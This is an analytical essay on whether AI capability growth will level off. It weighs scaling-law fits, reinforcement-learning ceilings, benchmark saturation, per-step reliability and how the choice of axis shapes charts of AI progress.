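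Solar growth may now be slowing. According to RenewEconomy, the industry association SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall by 8% in 2026, the first decline in over 20 years. Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026) reports that new installations in China dropped by 55% in the first nine months of the year, largely because the country had replaced fixed tariffs with compulsory auctions. A curve fitted to earlier installations could not have predicted that decision. Forecasts for later years also differ. SolarPower Europe expects 864 GW of additions in 2030, whereas pv magazine's *IEA warns global solar growth may plateau at 540 GW annually* (2025) describes an IEA scenario based on existing policies that averages 540 GW a year to 2035.

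*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects several premature forecasts of this kind, including a sigmoid fit to METR's time horizons. It also describes how the United Nations repeatedly projected that the fall in some countries' birth rates would soon slow down, but the rates kept falling at about the same pace. The essay suggests that South Korea's rate may finally have levelled off in 2025, while those of Colombia and Chile were still declining. These cases were chosen because the forecasts failed badly, so they do not indicate how often forecasts of a slowdown fail.

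### Growth that stopped about where expected

Some forecasts of when growth would stop have been right. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production in the United States would peak around 1970, and it did, although shale drilling took output past the old record decades later. Hubbert's method assumes that the total amount extracted from a finite stock of oil follows an S-curve, so yearly production, which is the slope of that curve, rises and then falls. He also predicted a worldwide peak between 1985 and 2000, but Sandberg and colleagues note that world production has kept increasing. Oil is finite in both cases, so knowing that a limit existed was not enough to predict when production would peak.

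The airspeed record also levelled off, at about 3,500 km/h, after several generations of engines. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that a good engineer could have worked out the limit of the last type, the ramjet, and that a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for something faster. The essay names nobody who made either prediction beforehand, so this may be hindsight. But the argument relies on engine physics and military budgets, which are better evidence of a limit than the earlier speed records.

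### What it takes to say where growth ends

People who object to exponential forecasts reasonably reply that an exponential is also certain to be wrong in the long run. This is easy to forget when a chart is still rising at its right-hand edge. A forecaster who publishes a ceiling and a date gives others something to check, while one who never says when growth will end avoids being wrong about it. Defenders answer that exponentials are only local approximations, like a builder's assumption that the ground under a house is flat. But unlike the builder, a forecaster usually does not know even roughly how far the approximation holds.

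Even a rough estimate of the ceiling would be useful, because raising the ceiling of a logistic curve tenfold delays its midpoint by only about 3.3 early doubling times. In the example above, the town reaches its midpoint on day 35 and the city on day 46. If time horizons followed a logistic curve with an early doubling time of seven months, a tenfold error in the ceiling would shift the midpoint by less than two years. The forecaster would still need to estimate the ceiling from evidence other than the curve.

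Epidemiologists can sometimes do this. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that leaves people immune, in a population that mixes evenly. New infections should begin to decline once the share of people who have had the disease reaches

1 - 1/R0

where R0 is the number of people each carrier infects at the start. If R0 is between 2 and 4, that share is between 50% and 75%, a much narrower range than the first few weeks of cases could provide. It will be wrong if people mix unevenly or change their behaviour, and R0 is itself hard to estimate for a new disease.

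The other remedies in the paper also depend on outside knowledge. One rule of thumb holds that forecasts become reliable once growth passes a third of the ceiling, but it helps only if the ceiling is estimated independently of the fit. When there is no other information about the ceiling, Sandberg and colleagues generally recommend treating one fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, because the true ceiling has often been much higher. They also mention a proposal to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and keep the highest ceiling. Both of these rules can fail if a limit takes effect abruptly, since growth could then stop well below the fitted ceiling.

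To predict where AI capability will stop growing, a forecaster would have to know which input will run out first, how much of it there is, and how much capability each additional unit provides. Forecasters can estimate the supply of chips, electricity or text without relying on the capability trend. But capability is measured in hours of human work or points on the ECI, so they also need a formula to convert a limit on any of these inputs into a ceiling on capability.

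## What diminishing returns to parameters, data and compute imply

A common argument is that AI capability will level off because each further unit of parameters, data or compute improves a model less than the one before, and none of these inputs can grow forever.

There is good evidence for the first two steps. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. It adds that people in most fields would take such increases as a sign that an approach was going badly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* supports the second step, giving uncertain returns and longer development cycles as reasons to expect slower growth in compute.

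Diminishing returns alone do not establish the third step, because they do not imply a ceiling. The logarithm of compute rises by the same amount whenever compute grows tenfold. Each added chip raises it by less than the last, but with enough chips it passes any given level. A score that followed this logarithm would rise in a straight line over time for as long as compute grew exponentially. Forethought describes an OpenAI chart of roughly this kind, in which the accuracy of o1 on a difficult mathematics exam rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. If compute stopped growing, such a score would level off at a height that depended on the amount of compute. Where capability levels off, if it does, therefore depends on the exact relation between inputs and results.

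### The scaling law of 2022

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the best-known formula for this relation. They trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They then fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set how large these two losses are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The original constants were E = 1.69, A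 = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

To test their results, the researchers trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a size penalty of 0.08 and a data penalty of 0.16, for a total loss of about 1.94. An earlier model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.05 and its data penalty is 0.25, for a total loss of about 1.99. The two used similar amounts of compute, since training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. Developers concluded that they should increase parameters and data at about the same rate, whereas earlier advice had favoured parameters.

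In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula to correct its constants. They found that the original fit was poor because the software had stopped before it reached the best answer and the published paper had rounded the exponents too coarsely. The original confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives another fit, based on 217 of the results. The last three columns below follow from each set of constants.

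| Fit | E | α | β | Reducible loss removed by 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve reducible loss | Reducible loss left in Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 30% | 90 times | 0.25 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 34% | 49 times | 0.16 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.91 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 37% | 33 times | 0.12 |

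Reducible loss is L - E, the part that more parameters and data could remove. All three fits are to the same set of experiments, but their estimates of Chinchilla's remaining reducible loss differ by a factor of two.

### What ten times the compute buys

If a developer always divides compute between parameters and data in the best way, both penalties shrink at the same rate. Reducible loss is then proportional to C^(-γ), where C is compute and

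γ = αβ/(α + β)

With the original exponents, γ is 0.154. Ten times the compute cuts reducible loss by about 30%, since 10^(-0.154) is about 0.70. Halving reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, or 2^(1/0.154). The table starts from Chinchilla's compute, split between parameters and data in the way that minimises loss under the original constants.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
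|---|---|---|
| 1 × | 0.240 | 1.930 |
| 10 × | 0.169 | 1.859 |
| 100 × | 0.118 | 1.808 |
| 1,000 × | 0.083 | 1.773 |
| 10,000 × | 0.058 | 1.748 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.071 and the fourth by only 0.025, even though the fourth adds a thousand times as much compute. The four increases together multiply compute by 10,000 and lower total loss by about 9%.

Returns can be even poorer on other data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 from small experiments that used different text and split it into tokens differently. At that rate, halving reducible loss would take about 1,700 times the compute.

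Diminishing returns also limit how far a company can get ahead by using more compute. A company with 100 times its rival's compute has about half the rival's reducible loss. If both then scale up compute by the same factor, the ratio of their losses stays the same but the difference shrinks. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that even companies whose compute grows exponentially faster than others' will eventually have little advantage in capability. Its model assumes that everyone trains to predict the same kind of text and that differences in loss are a good guide to differences in capability. The second assumption is weaker, because a slightly lower error rate may let a model complete much longer tasks.

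### Why a power law alone does not make an S-curve

Now suppose that compute grows by a factor of four a year, the rate that Forethought cites for recent years. Substituting exponential growth into the power law gives

L - E = R e^(-kt)

where R is the reducible loss at the start, t is the time in years, and k is γ ln 4, or about 0.21. Reducible loss falls by 19% a year and halves about every 3.3 years.

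The loss falls fastest on the first day and more slowly from then on, so the curve has no inflection point. It resembles only the last part of a logistic curve, where the remaining gap also closes at a constant percentage rate. Someone who saw only that part could not tell the two curves apart.

Faster growth in compute would compress this curve, and slower growth would stretch it. Forethought also cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Combined with the growth in compute, this is equivalent to compute growing twelvefold a year, and reducible loss would fall by 32% a year instead of 19%. If compute stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving, the loss would immediately stop falling, probably well above E.

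The plateau argument is therefore right that pretraining loss approaches a limit. But a flattening loss curve is no evidence that progress has recently passed a turning point, because under the formula the curve flattens from the beginning. The formula also doesn't determine how capability changes as the loss approaches its limit.

### Irreducible loss

Three things could create a true ceiling: irreducible loss, a shortage of data, and a training method that saturates.

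*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates irreducible loss with the uncertainty an ideal predictor still has about the next token after reading everything before it. More parameters and training data don't reduce this uncertainty, but more context can. For example, a reader who knows who wrote a message may be better able to guess the next name in it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) reports that the uncertainty falls as the preceding text gets longer, and that different types of model give consistent estimates of how fast. E is thus a limit for a particular body of text and amount of context.

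Predictability also varies with the kind of text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay its author describes as partly intuition from training models, notes that difficult mathematics and code are often easier for good models to predict than random internet text. Each step of a proof narrows what can come next, even when the proof is hard to follow, whereas a blogger may go off on a tangent for no reason.

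One recent estimate puts the lowest achievable loss very close to that of current models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the best model in its comparison, has a loss of 0.334 on recent text, and estimates the irreducible loss at 0.317. Both figures are per byte of text, so models that use different tokens can be compared. If the estimate is right, only about 5% of this model's loss could still be removed. But the measured loss shows only that the limit is no higher than 0.334. The 0.317 figure depends on the formula used to extrapolate, and the paper treats several possible limits as assumptions to test.

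Such estimates are fragile because a change in the exponent can offset a change in the limit. Over the range of existing models, a high limit that the loss approaches quickly can look much like a low limit that it approaches slowly. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, varied the assumed limit and found that lowering it reduced every fitted exponent. In the three fits to the Chinchilla results, the limit E and the exponent β also rise together.

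The limit can be close enough to make further scaling almost pointless. *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models* (2022) fitted curves to the performance of models that predict which items people will click on. According to those curves, even infinite parameters, data and compute would reduce the normalised loss only to 0.98, about 2% below the starting level. Clicks are apparently hard to predict from the information these models have.

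In his post for OpenAI, Pachocki expects loss to improve more slowly as models approach the limit, but he also expects each small improvement to bring a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, capability could grow rapidly even while the loss curve is nearly flat.

The formula might also fail before models reach the limit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that scaling laws have held over six orders of magnitude of model size, but calls them empirical regularities that may break down beyond current experience. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) argues that the loss of very large models already falls more slowly than a power law predicts, because only one component of it improves reliably with size. A formula that omits irreducible loss would also appear to fail this way, because irreducible loss makes up a growing share of the total as the rest shrinks.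 Forethought raises a similar objection to the Chinchilla results, in which total loss bends away from a power law as compute rises. Irreducible loss alone can produce such a bend, even when reducible loss follows a power law exactly.

### Running out of data

A shortage of data keeps the loss above E. With a fixed number of tokens, the data penalty B/D^β stays constant however large the model becomes. For Gopher's 300 billion tokens and the original constants, the loss could not fall below 1.94. By this formula, an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's data would only match Chinchilla. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* derives a law in which only the larger of the two penalties counts, so scaling one input far ahead of the other brings no benefit.

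The formula treats every token as new text. A developer who has run out of new text can train on the same text again, but the 2022 experiments do not show how much that helps. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, developers now almost always train language models with fewer than four passes over the data, and repeat only carefully chosen parts.

The same essay argues that the content of the data matters as much as the amount. If a dataset were very simple, a model could learn all of it, and a larger model would gain nothing. Ordinary web text is complex enough to avoid this problem, but it has few examples of the skills developers now want most, such as proving new theorems or building entire programs. A larger model trained on it would keep getting better at predicting gossip and forum posts but improve only slowly at research mathematics. Developers therefore pay experts to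 write suitable examples, or have models generate them. If this works, the amount of text on the internet does not strictly limit the supply of useful data, though the supply of experts and checkable problems may come to limit it.

### Reinforcement learning that levels off

Reinforcement learning gives better evidence than pretraining for S-curves in compute. In this later stage of training, a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it, where a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a computer could check. After every 100 training steps, they had the model attempt 1,000 other problems 16 times each. They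 fitted the average success rate with

R = R0 + (A - R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the success rate after an amount of compute C, and R0 is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness. (A and B are unrelated to the constants in the pretraining law.)

This formula turns into a logistic curve when compute grows exponentially. If compute grows at a rate g and reaches Cmid at time t0, then (Cmid/C)^B equals e^(-Bg(t - t0)), and

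R = R0 + (A - R0)/(1 + e^(-Bg(t - t0)))

Progress over time would then start slowly, reach an inflection point at t0 and level off at a ceiling of A. The ceiling is partly due to the choice of measure, since a success rate cannot exceed 100%, but the fitted ceilings were well below 100%.

In the longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the next 50,000. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 64.5%, and the success rate leveled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same data predicted an eventual success rate of 100%. In a second test, with a much larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 45,000.

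These forecasts are impressive, but they extend only two to three times beyond the compute used for fitting. The fitting procedure also considered only midpoints between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours, so a fit to 50,000 GPU-hours of data had to place the midpoint within the range already observed. That was evidently reasonable for this run, but the procedure could not have identified a later midpoint.

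*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the plateau typically appears only at a late stage, which most compute-limited training runs never reach. It compares the sigmoid with a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, which has no ceiling. Both fitted the observed results with an average R² above 0.99, so a good fit alone could not show whether there was a ceiling. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute, but those for coding and planning varied more.

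The ceilings that Khatri and colleagues found depended on the model and how it was trained. More precise arithmetic in the last layer of one version of the model raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the margin of error of about 0.02. Using larger batches of problems and letting the model write longer solutions also raised the ceiling, although both slowed early progress. The larger model beat the smaller one's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Several other changes affected only how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

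Each S-curve therefore describes one model trained by one method on one set of problems. A developer who continues that run will get less and less from it, but changing the method or starting from a better pretrained model may begin a new curve with a higher ceiling. Such improvements may not always be available, and methods that look better early in training sometimes have lower ceilings.

### Small models that overtake large ones

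Some sceptics argue that scale is becoming less important. The computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) and developed the argument in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than 5% of its parameters. Hooker found that such results were common among two years of submissions to a public leaderboard for open models.

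She attributes much of the progress to methods that need little additional training compute, such as teaching models to follow instructions, training small models on the outputs of larger ones, and having models reason step by step or look up documents. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* quotes her essay's description of their record on actual tasks as "murky or inconsistent". If she is right, a company that plans its next data centre from a scaling law can predict its model's pretraining loss well, but can't reliably predict how well the model will do the tasks customers use it for.

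Hooker expects progress to continue through other sources, including synthetic data, better interfaces and more computation when a model answers a question. Her argument is therefore evidence against relying on ever-larger models. Anyone who cites it as evidence for a general plateau also needs a reason to think these other sources will run out.

The small models in these comparisons are also newer, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of size. Chinchilla beat a model four times its size in 2022, which the scaling law explains by the fact that Chinchilla had trained on nearly five times as much text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* suggests that better data explain much of the later pattern too. A small model that trains mainly on mathematics and code can learn those skills before a larger one has learned them from ordinary web pages. Testing whether size still matters would require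 comparing large and small models trained with the same methods.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. They combined results from the leaderboard with tests of about 2,400 other open models released up to March 2026, and estimated the score that only the top 2% of models of a given size would exceed. For models with 13 billion parameters, this score rose from 3% to 94% on a hard mathematics test between the start and end of their data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. A plausible explanation is that a small model can learn a method of solving problems but has less room to store facts.

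Zhang and colleagues also estimated that extra parameters helped more at the end of the period than at the beginning on both tests. Hooker's examples are real, but they do not show that size has stopped mattering. Compute also predicted the best scores more consistently after developers had trained the models further. Before that, a model with more pretraining compute sometimes scored lower than one with less.

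Another reply to Hooker is that better algorithms can raise the return on compute. A method that lets a small model match an old large one may help a new large model even more. Gundlach and Fogelson's team tested this by removing improvements from a modern language model and measuring how much extra compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and by about the same factor at every scale tested. But the advantage of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grew with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

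Forethought argued that algorithmic progress divides the compute required by a constant but doesn't improve the poor scaling. That seems right for most of the improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested, but wrong for the transformer, which had a better scaling exponent. They estimate that the transformer and the better balance of parameters and data found in 2022 account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains up to 2023 that they could explain. This estimate extrapolates far beyond their own models, which had at most 29 million parameters.

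Scaling exponents may still be improving. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a method that enlarges a model during training and gives it a better exponent than ordinary training. The researchers fitted a scaling law to small runs, then trained a model with 8 times the compute of the largest one. Its loss was slightly lower than the law predicted. Leading models use vastly more compute, and it is not yet known whether the advantage holds at that scale.

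A better exponent makes compute more valuable, but it also makes algorithmic progress depend on compute. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers without much compute could miss a method that helps only at large scale, because it may look unimpressive in a small experiment. They conclude that a limit on chips or electricity might slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. In that case the second step of the plateau argument would matter more than it first seems, because the improvements that might make up for a shortage of compute would become harder to find.

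## How the choice of scale changes the shape of progress

Pachocki expects that intelligence can increase sharply while loss barely changes, which depends on how loss is converted into a measure of intelligence. Such conversions can change the shape of almost any record of progress. The same series of models can follow a straight line, an exponential or an S-curve, depending on what the vertical axis measures.

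### Why scores on a fixed test trace an S-curve

Item response theory is the branch of statistics behind the ECI and many school examinations. It uses the same formula for a single question as the ECI does for a whole benchmark:

p = σ(a(C - D))

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, C is ability, D is difficulty, a is the slope, and σ(x) is short for 1/(1 + e^(-x)).

Suppose that ability rises by a fixed amount g each year and matches the difficulty of a test at time t0. Then C - D equals g(t - t0), and the score is

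p = 1/(1 + e^(-ag(t - t0)))

This is a logistic curve in time, with a ceiling of 100% and a growth rate of ag. The score rises faster and faster until it reaches 50%, then more and more slowly, even though ability rises at a constant pace throughout. A harder test produces the same curve at a later date, and a test with a steeper slope produces a curve that rises over a shorter period.

Rearranging the first formula recovers ability from the score:

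ln(p/(1 - p)) = a(C - D)

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It is zero at a score of 50% and has no upper or lower limit, so steady gains in ability appear as a straight line on this scale.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, moved through almost the whole sigmoid curve in 14 months. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems, each of which condenses several weeks of research into an answer that a computer can check. According to the Chinese technology site 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), the best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%, and Epoch AI's website once said that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. Epoch AI later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4*), 19% for Gemini 3 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*),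 and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). The last two scores below come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model.

| Model | Version of the test | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | Original | About 5% | -2.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | -1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% | -1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | -0.5 |
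| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | 83.0% | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 97.6% | 3.7 |

The score rose by 45 points from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.6 Sol and by 15 points from there to GPT-6 Astra. On a log-odds scale, both increases are about 2.1.

The two versions of the test are not strictly comparable. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Even a capable model rarely gets credit on a faulty problem, so some of the jump from 38% to 83% probably came from the revision. In November 2025, Epoch AI had also given models ten times as many tokens per problem because models were increasingly running out.

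The last row shows the effect of saturation. Two of the 43 problems are public, and the 97.6% score represents 40 correct answers on the other 41, so even a large further advance could add at most one more. One more mistake would have lowered the log-odds from 3.7 to 3.0, and one fewer would have made them infinite. At this level, an extra unit of ability raises the score about a tenth as much as it would at 50%, because the curve's slope is ap(1 - p).

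Other tests catch the same pair of models at different points on their curves.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 0% | 3% | 3 |

Progress looks almost stopped on GPQA Diamond alone but explosive on Terminal-Bench Science alone. The tests also cover different skills, so their positions on the curve may not explain all of the difference.

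The last test has the opposite problem from saturation, because it was too hard for most of the models tested. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. To solve one, a model must write a proof or disproof that a computer can verify. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. Those four can't be ranked by their scores of zero, just as they couldn't be if they had all scored perfectly.

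### How small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

Accuracy can also flatten while the length of the tasks a model can finish grows exponentially. Suppose that a task consists of n steps, that the model gets each step right with probability p whatever happened before, and that any error ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is then p^n. Setting this equal to one half and solving for n gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

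n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 90% to 99% adds nine points, while raising it from 99.9% to 99.99% adds less than a tenth of a point, but each change multiplies the length of task the model can complete half the time by about ten. When errors are rare, this length is close to 0.69/ε steps, where ε is the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. If ε falls by a constant percentage each year, accuracy levels off near 100% while task length grows exponentially.

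The same formula can produce a logistic curve. Suppose that training removes most errors at a steady rate k but that a small error rate m always remains, so that ε = m + ε0 e^(-kt). Then

n = (0.69/m)/(1 + (ε0/m)e^(-kt))

The number of steps a model can manage has a ceiling of 0.69/m, where m is the permanent error rate per step. If m were 0.01%, the ceiling would be about 6,900 steps, and a model that could manage 69 steps would be only 1% below the exponential curve. It is unknown whether real models have a permanent error rate.

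For this mechanism to explain METR's trend, step errors would have to fall much faster than pretraining loss. Growth in compute alone would imply that reducible loss falls 19% a year. If step errors had fallen at the same rate, task length would have doubled every 3.3 years, whereas METR found that it doubled in months.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the step formula and then tests models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment, with 32 billion parameters, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Larger models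 went longer without an error, with no sign of diminishing returns, although the researchers tested at most four sizes from any one family.

At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without an error. But accuracy dropped as the task went on, and the researchers suspected that models were imitating their own mistakes. To check, they replaced the record of earlier turns with one containing a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors it contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled a long record well if it was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors. The reasoning models in this experiment were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong.

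In another experiment, the researchers measured the longest list of words that a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step were equally reliable, these lengths would correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish the three models, even though GPT-5's list was about 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

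Adding up a list is very different from a software project, where an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) has to choose among many possible actions. Sinha and colleagues call success on their addition task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

### Where the independence assumption fails

Errors on real tasks can make later steps harder, but agents can sometimes repair them. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes measuring each stage of a task separately, multiplying the success rates, and comparing the product with the success rate on the whole task. An agent that succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something else must be causing failures, such as an early edit that broke something a later repair depended on.

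*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) made this comparison on chains of up to 20 linked software requests and found the opposite result. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when it did them separately, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for a chain of 20, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a chain can pass even if the agent would have failed some checks on individual segments.

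Recovery can matter as much as accuracy. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps but repairs nine errors out of ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it can complete tasks of 693 steps half the time, instead of 69. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from a similar model that success over a long run depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs its errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents that received no error message noticed their mistake in only about one run in seven. The study covered failed runs, so this figure probably understates how often agents recover.

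*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, calls the assumption of independent errors a useful null model rather than a confirmed law, and reports that long runs tend either to go well or to derail completely. The step counts in the table are therefore poor forecasts for any particular agent. Still, when uncorrected errors are already rare, a small gain in accuracy that halves them can roughly double the length of task an agent can finish.

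### One picture on two axes

Lewis applies this kind of reasoning to the two best-known charts of AI progress. The ECI has risen roughly linearly, and the time horizon has risen exponentially. He argues that the charts show essentially the same trend with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither axis is the true scale of capability.

The formulas support the first half of this argument. METR's model gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as

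p = σ(α(ln h - ln t)) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^α)

where h is the time horizon and α is a slope. The first version is item response theory again, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. The second uses plain hours. They give the same probability for every task, so no test result can show whether ability "really" grows in a straight line, like ln h, or exponentially, like h.

In the following hypothetical example, the time horizon quadruples every year and α is 1.

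| Year | Time horizon in hours | Doublings above or below one hour | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | -2 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 94% | 50% |
| 5 | 64 | 6 | 98% | 80% |

The second column grows exponentially and the third grows linearly. Success on one-hour tasks appears to have plateaued, while success on 16-hour tasks is still growing at close to its fastest rate.

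Lewis finds the same pattern in METR's data. The share of METR's tasks that a model completes rises roughly in line with the logarithm of its time horizon, by about 6 percentage points for each doubling. The logarithm of the time horizon also tracks the ECI fairly closely.

His first argument against hours as the true scale is that the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with the difficulty of a task, and a more skilled person is faster by some multiple. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside programmers on tasks taken from METR's codebase, but few people would call them ten times as capable. The exponential growth on METR's chart may therefore reflect how the time people need increases with difficulty more than how AI improves.

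Lewis adds that taking hours literally has odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so on this scale a single update added 426 minutes, more than the entire previous history of AI. But the same is true of any quantity that more than doubles in one step, and nobody finds it absurd when the quantity is solar capacity. It seems absurd here because people's intuitive sense of capability does not match hours, which is Lewis's point, but that intuition is not a measurement either.

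Lewis is just as critical of the ECI. Its intervals depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve, and that these curves differ only in position and steepness. Other S-shaped curves might fit just as well and would space the models differently, though he expects this to change only the details. He worries more about the choice of tests. People design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so a change in the available tests can look like a change in the pace of AI progress. Both charts show faster progress from about 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but many new tests of reasoning appeared then too.

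If Lewis is right, the data establish which of two models is more capable, and perhaps roughly which of two gaps in capability is larger, but not whether capability itself is growing exponentially. Inflection points also depend on the choice of scale, since the log-odds of a benchmark score may have none even though the score itself has one at 50%.

### Units that matter in themselves

People can reply that they don't need a true scale of capability, because some units matter in themselves. Employers pay for hours of work, and a model that can complete a 16-hour task may save them 16 hours of wages whether or not it is four times as "capable" as one that can complete a 4-hour task. Gains measured in money don't need to be converted into anything else. Mathematicians can count solved Erdős problems without a theory of intelligence, because each solution is a new piece of mathematics.

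Lewis accepts much of this and regards economic measures as the least bad option. But he points out that the time horizon is only loosely tied to economic value. While it rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026, METR's studies of programmers found productivity effects ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. A model with an 8-hour time horizon is also far from being able to do a day's work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically.

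Meaningful units can also give conflicting pictures of progress. In the Erdős test, Epoch AI spent roughly $20,000 on GPT-6 Astra's official run, which solved two problems. Further attempts brought the total to five, at a cost of over $220,000 in computing. Spending about eleven times as much produced only two and a half times as many solutions, so a chart of solutions against spending would show steeply diminishing returns, even though the model had just saturated Tier 4.

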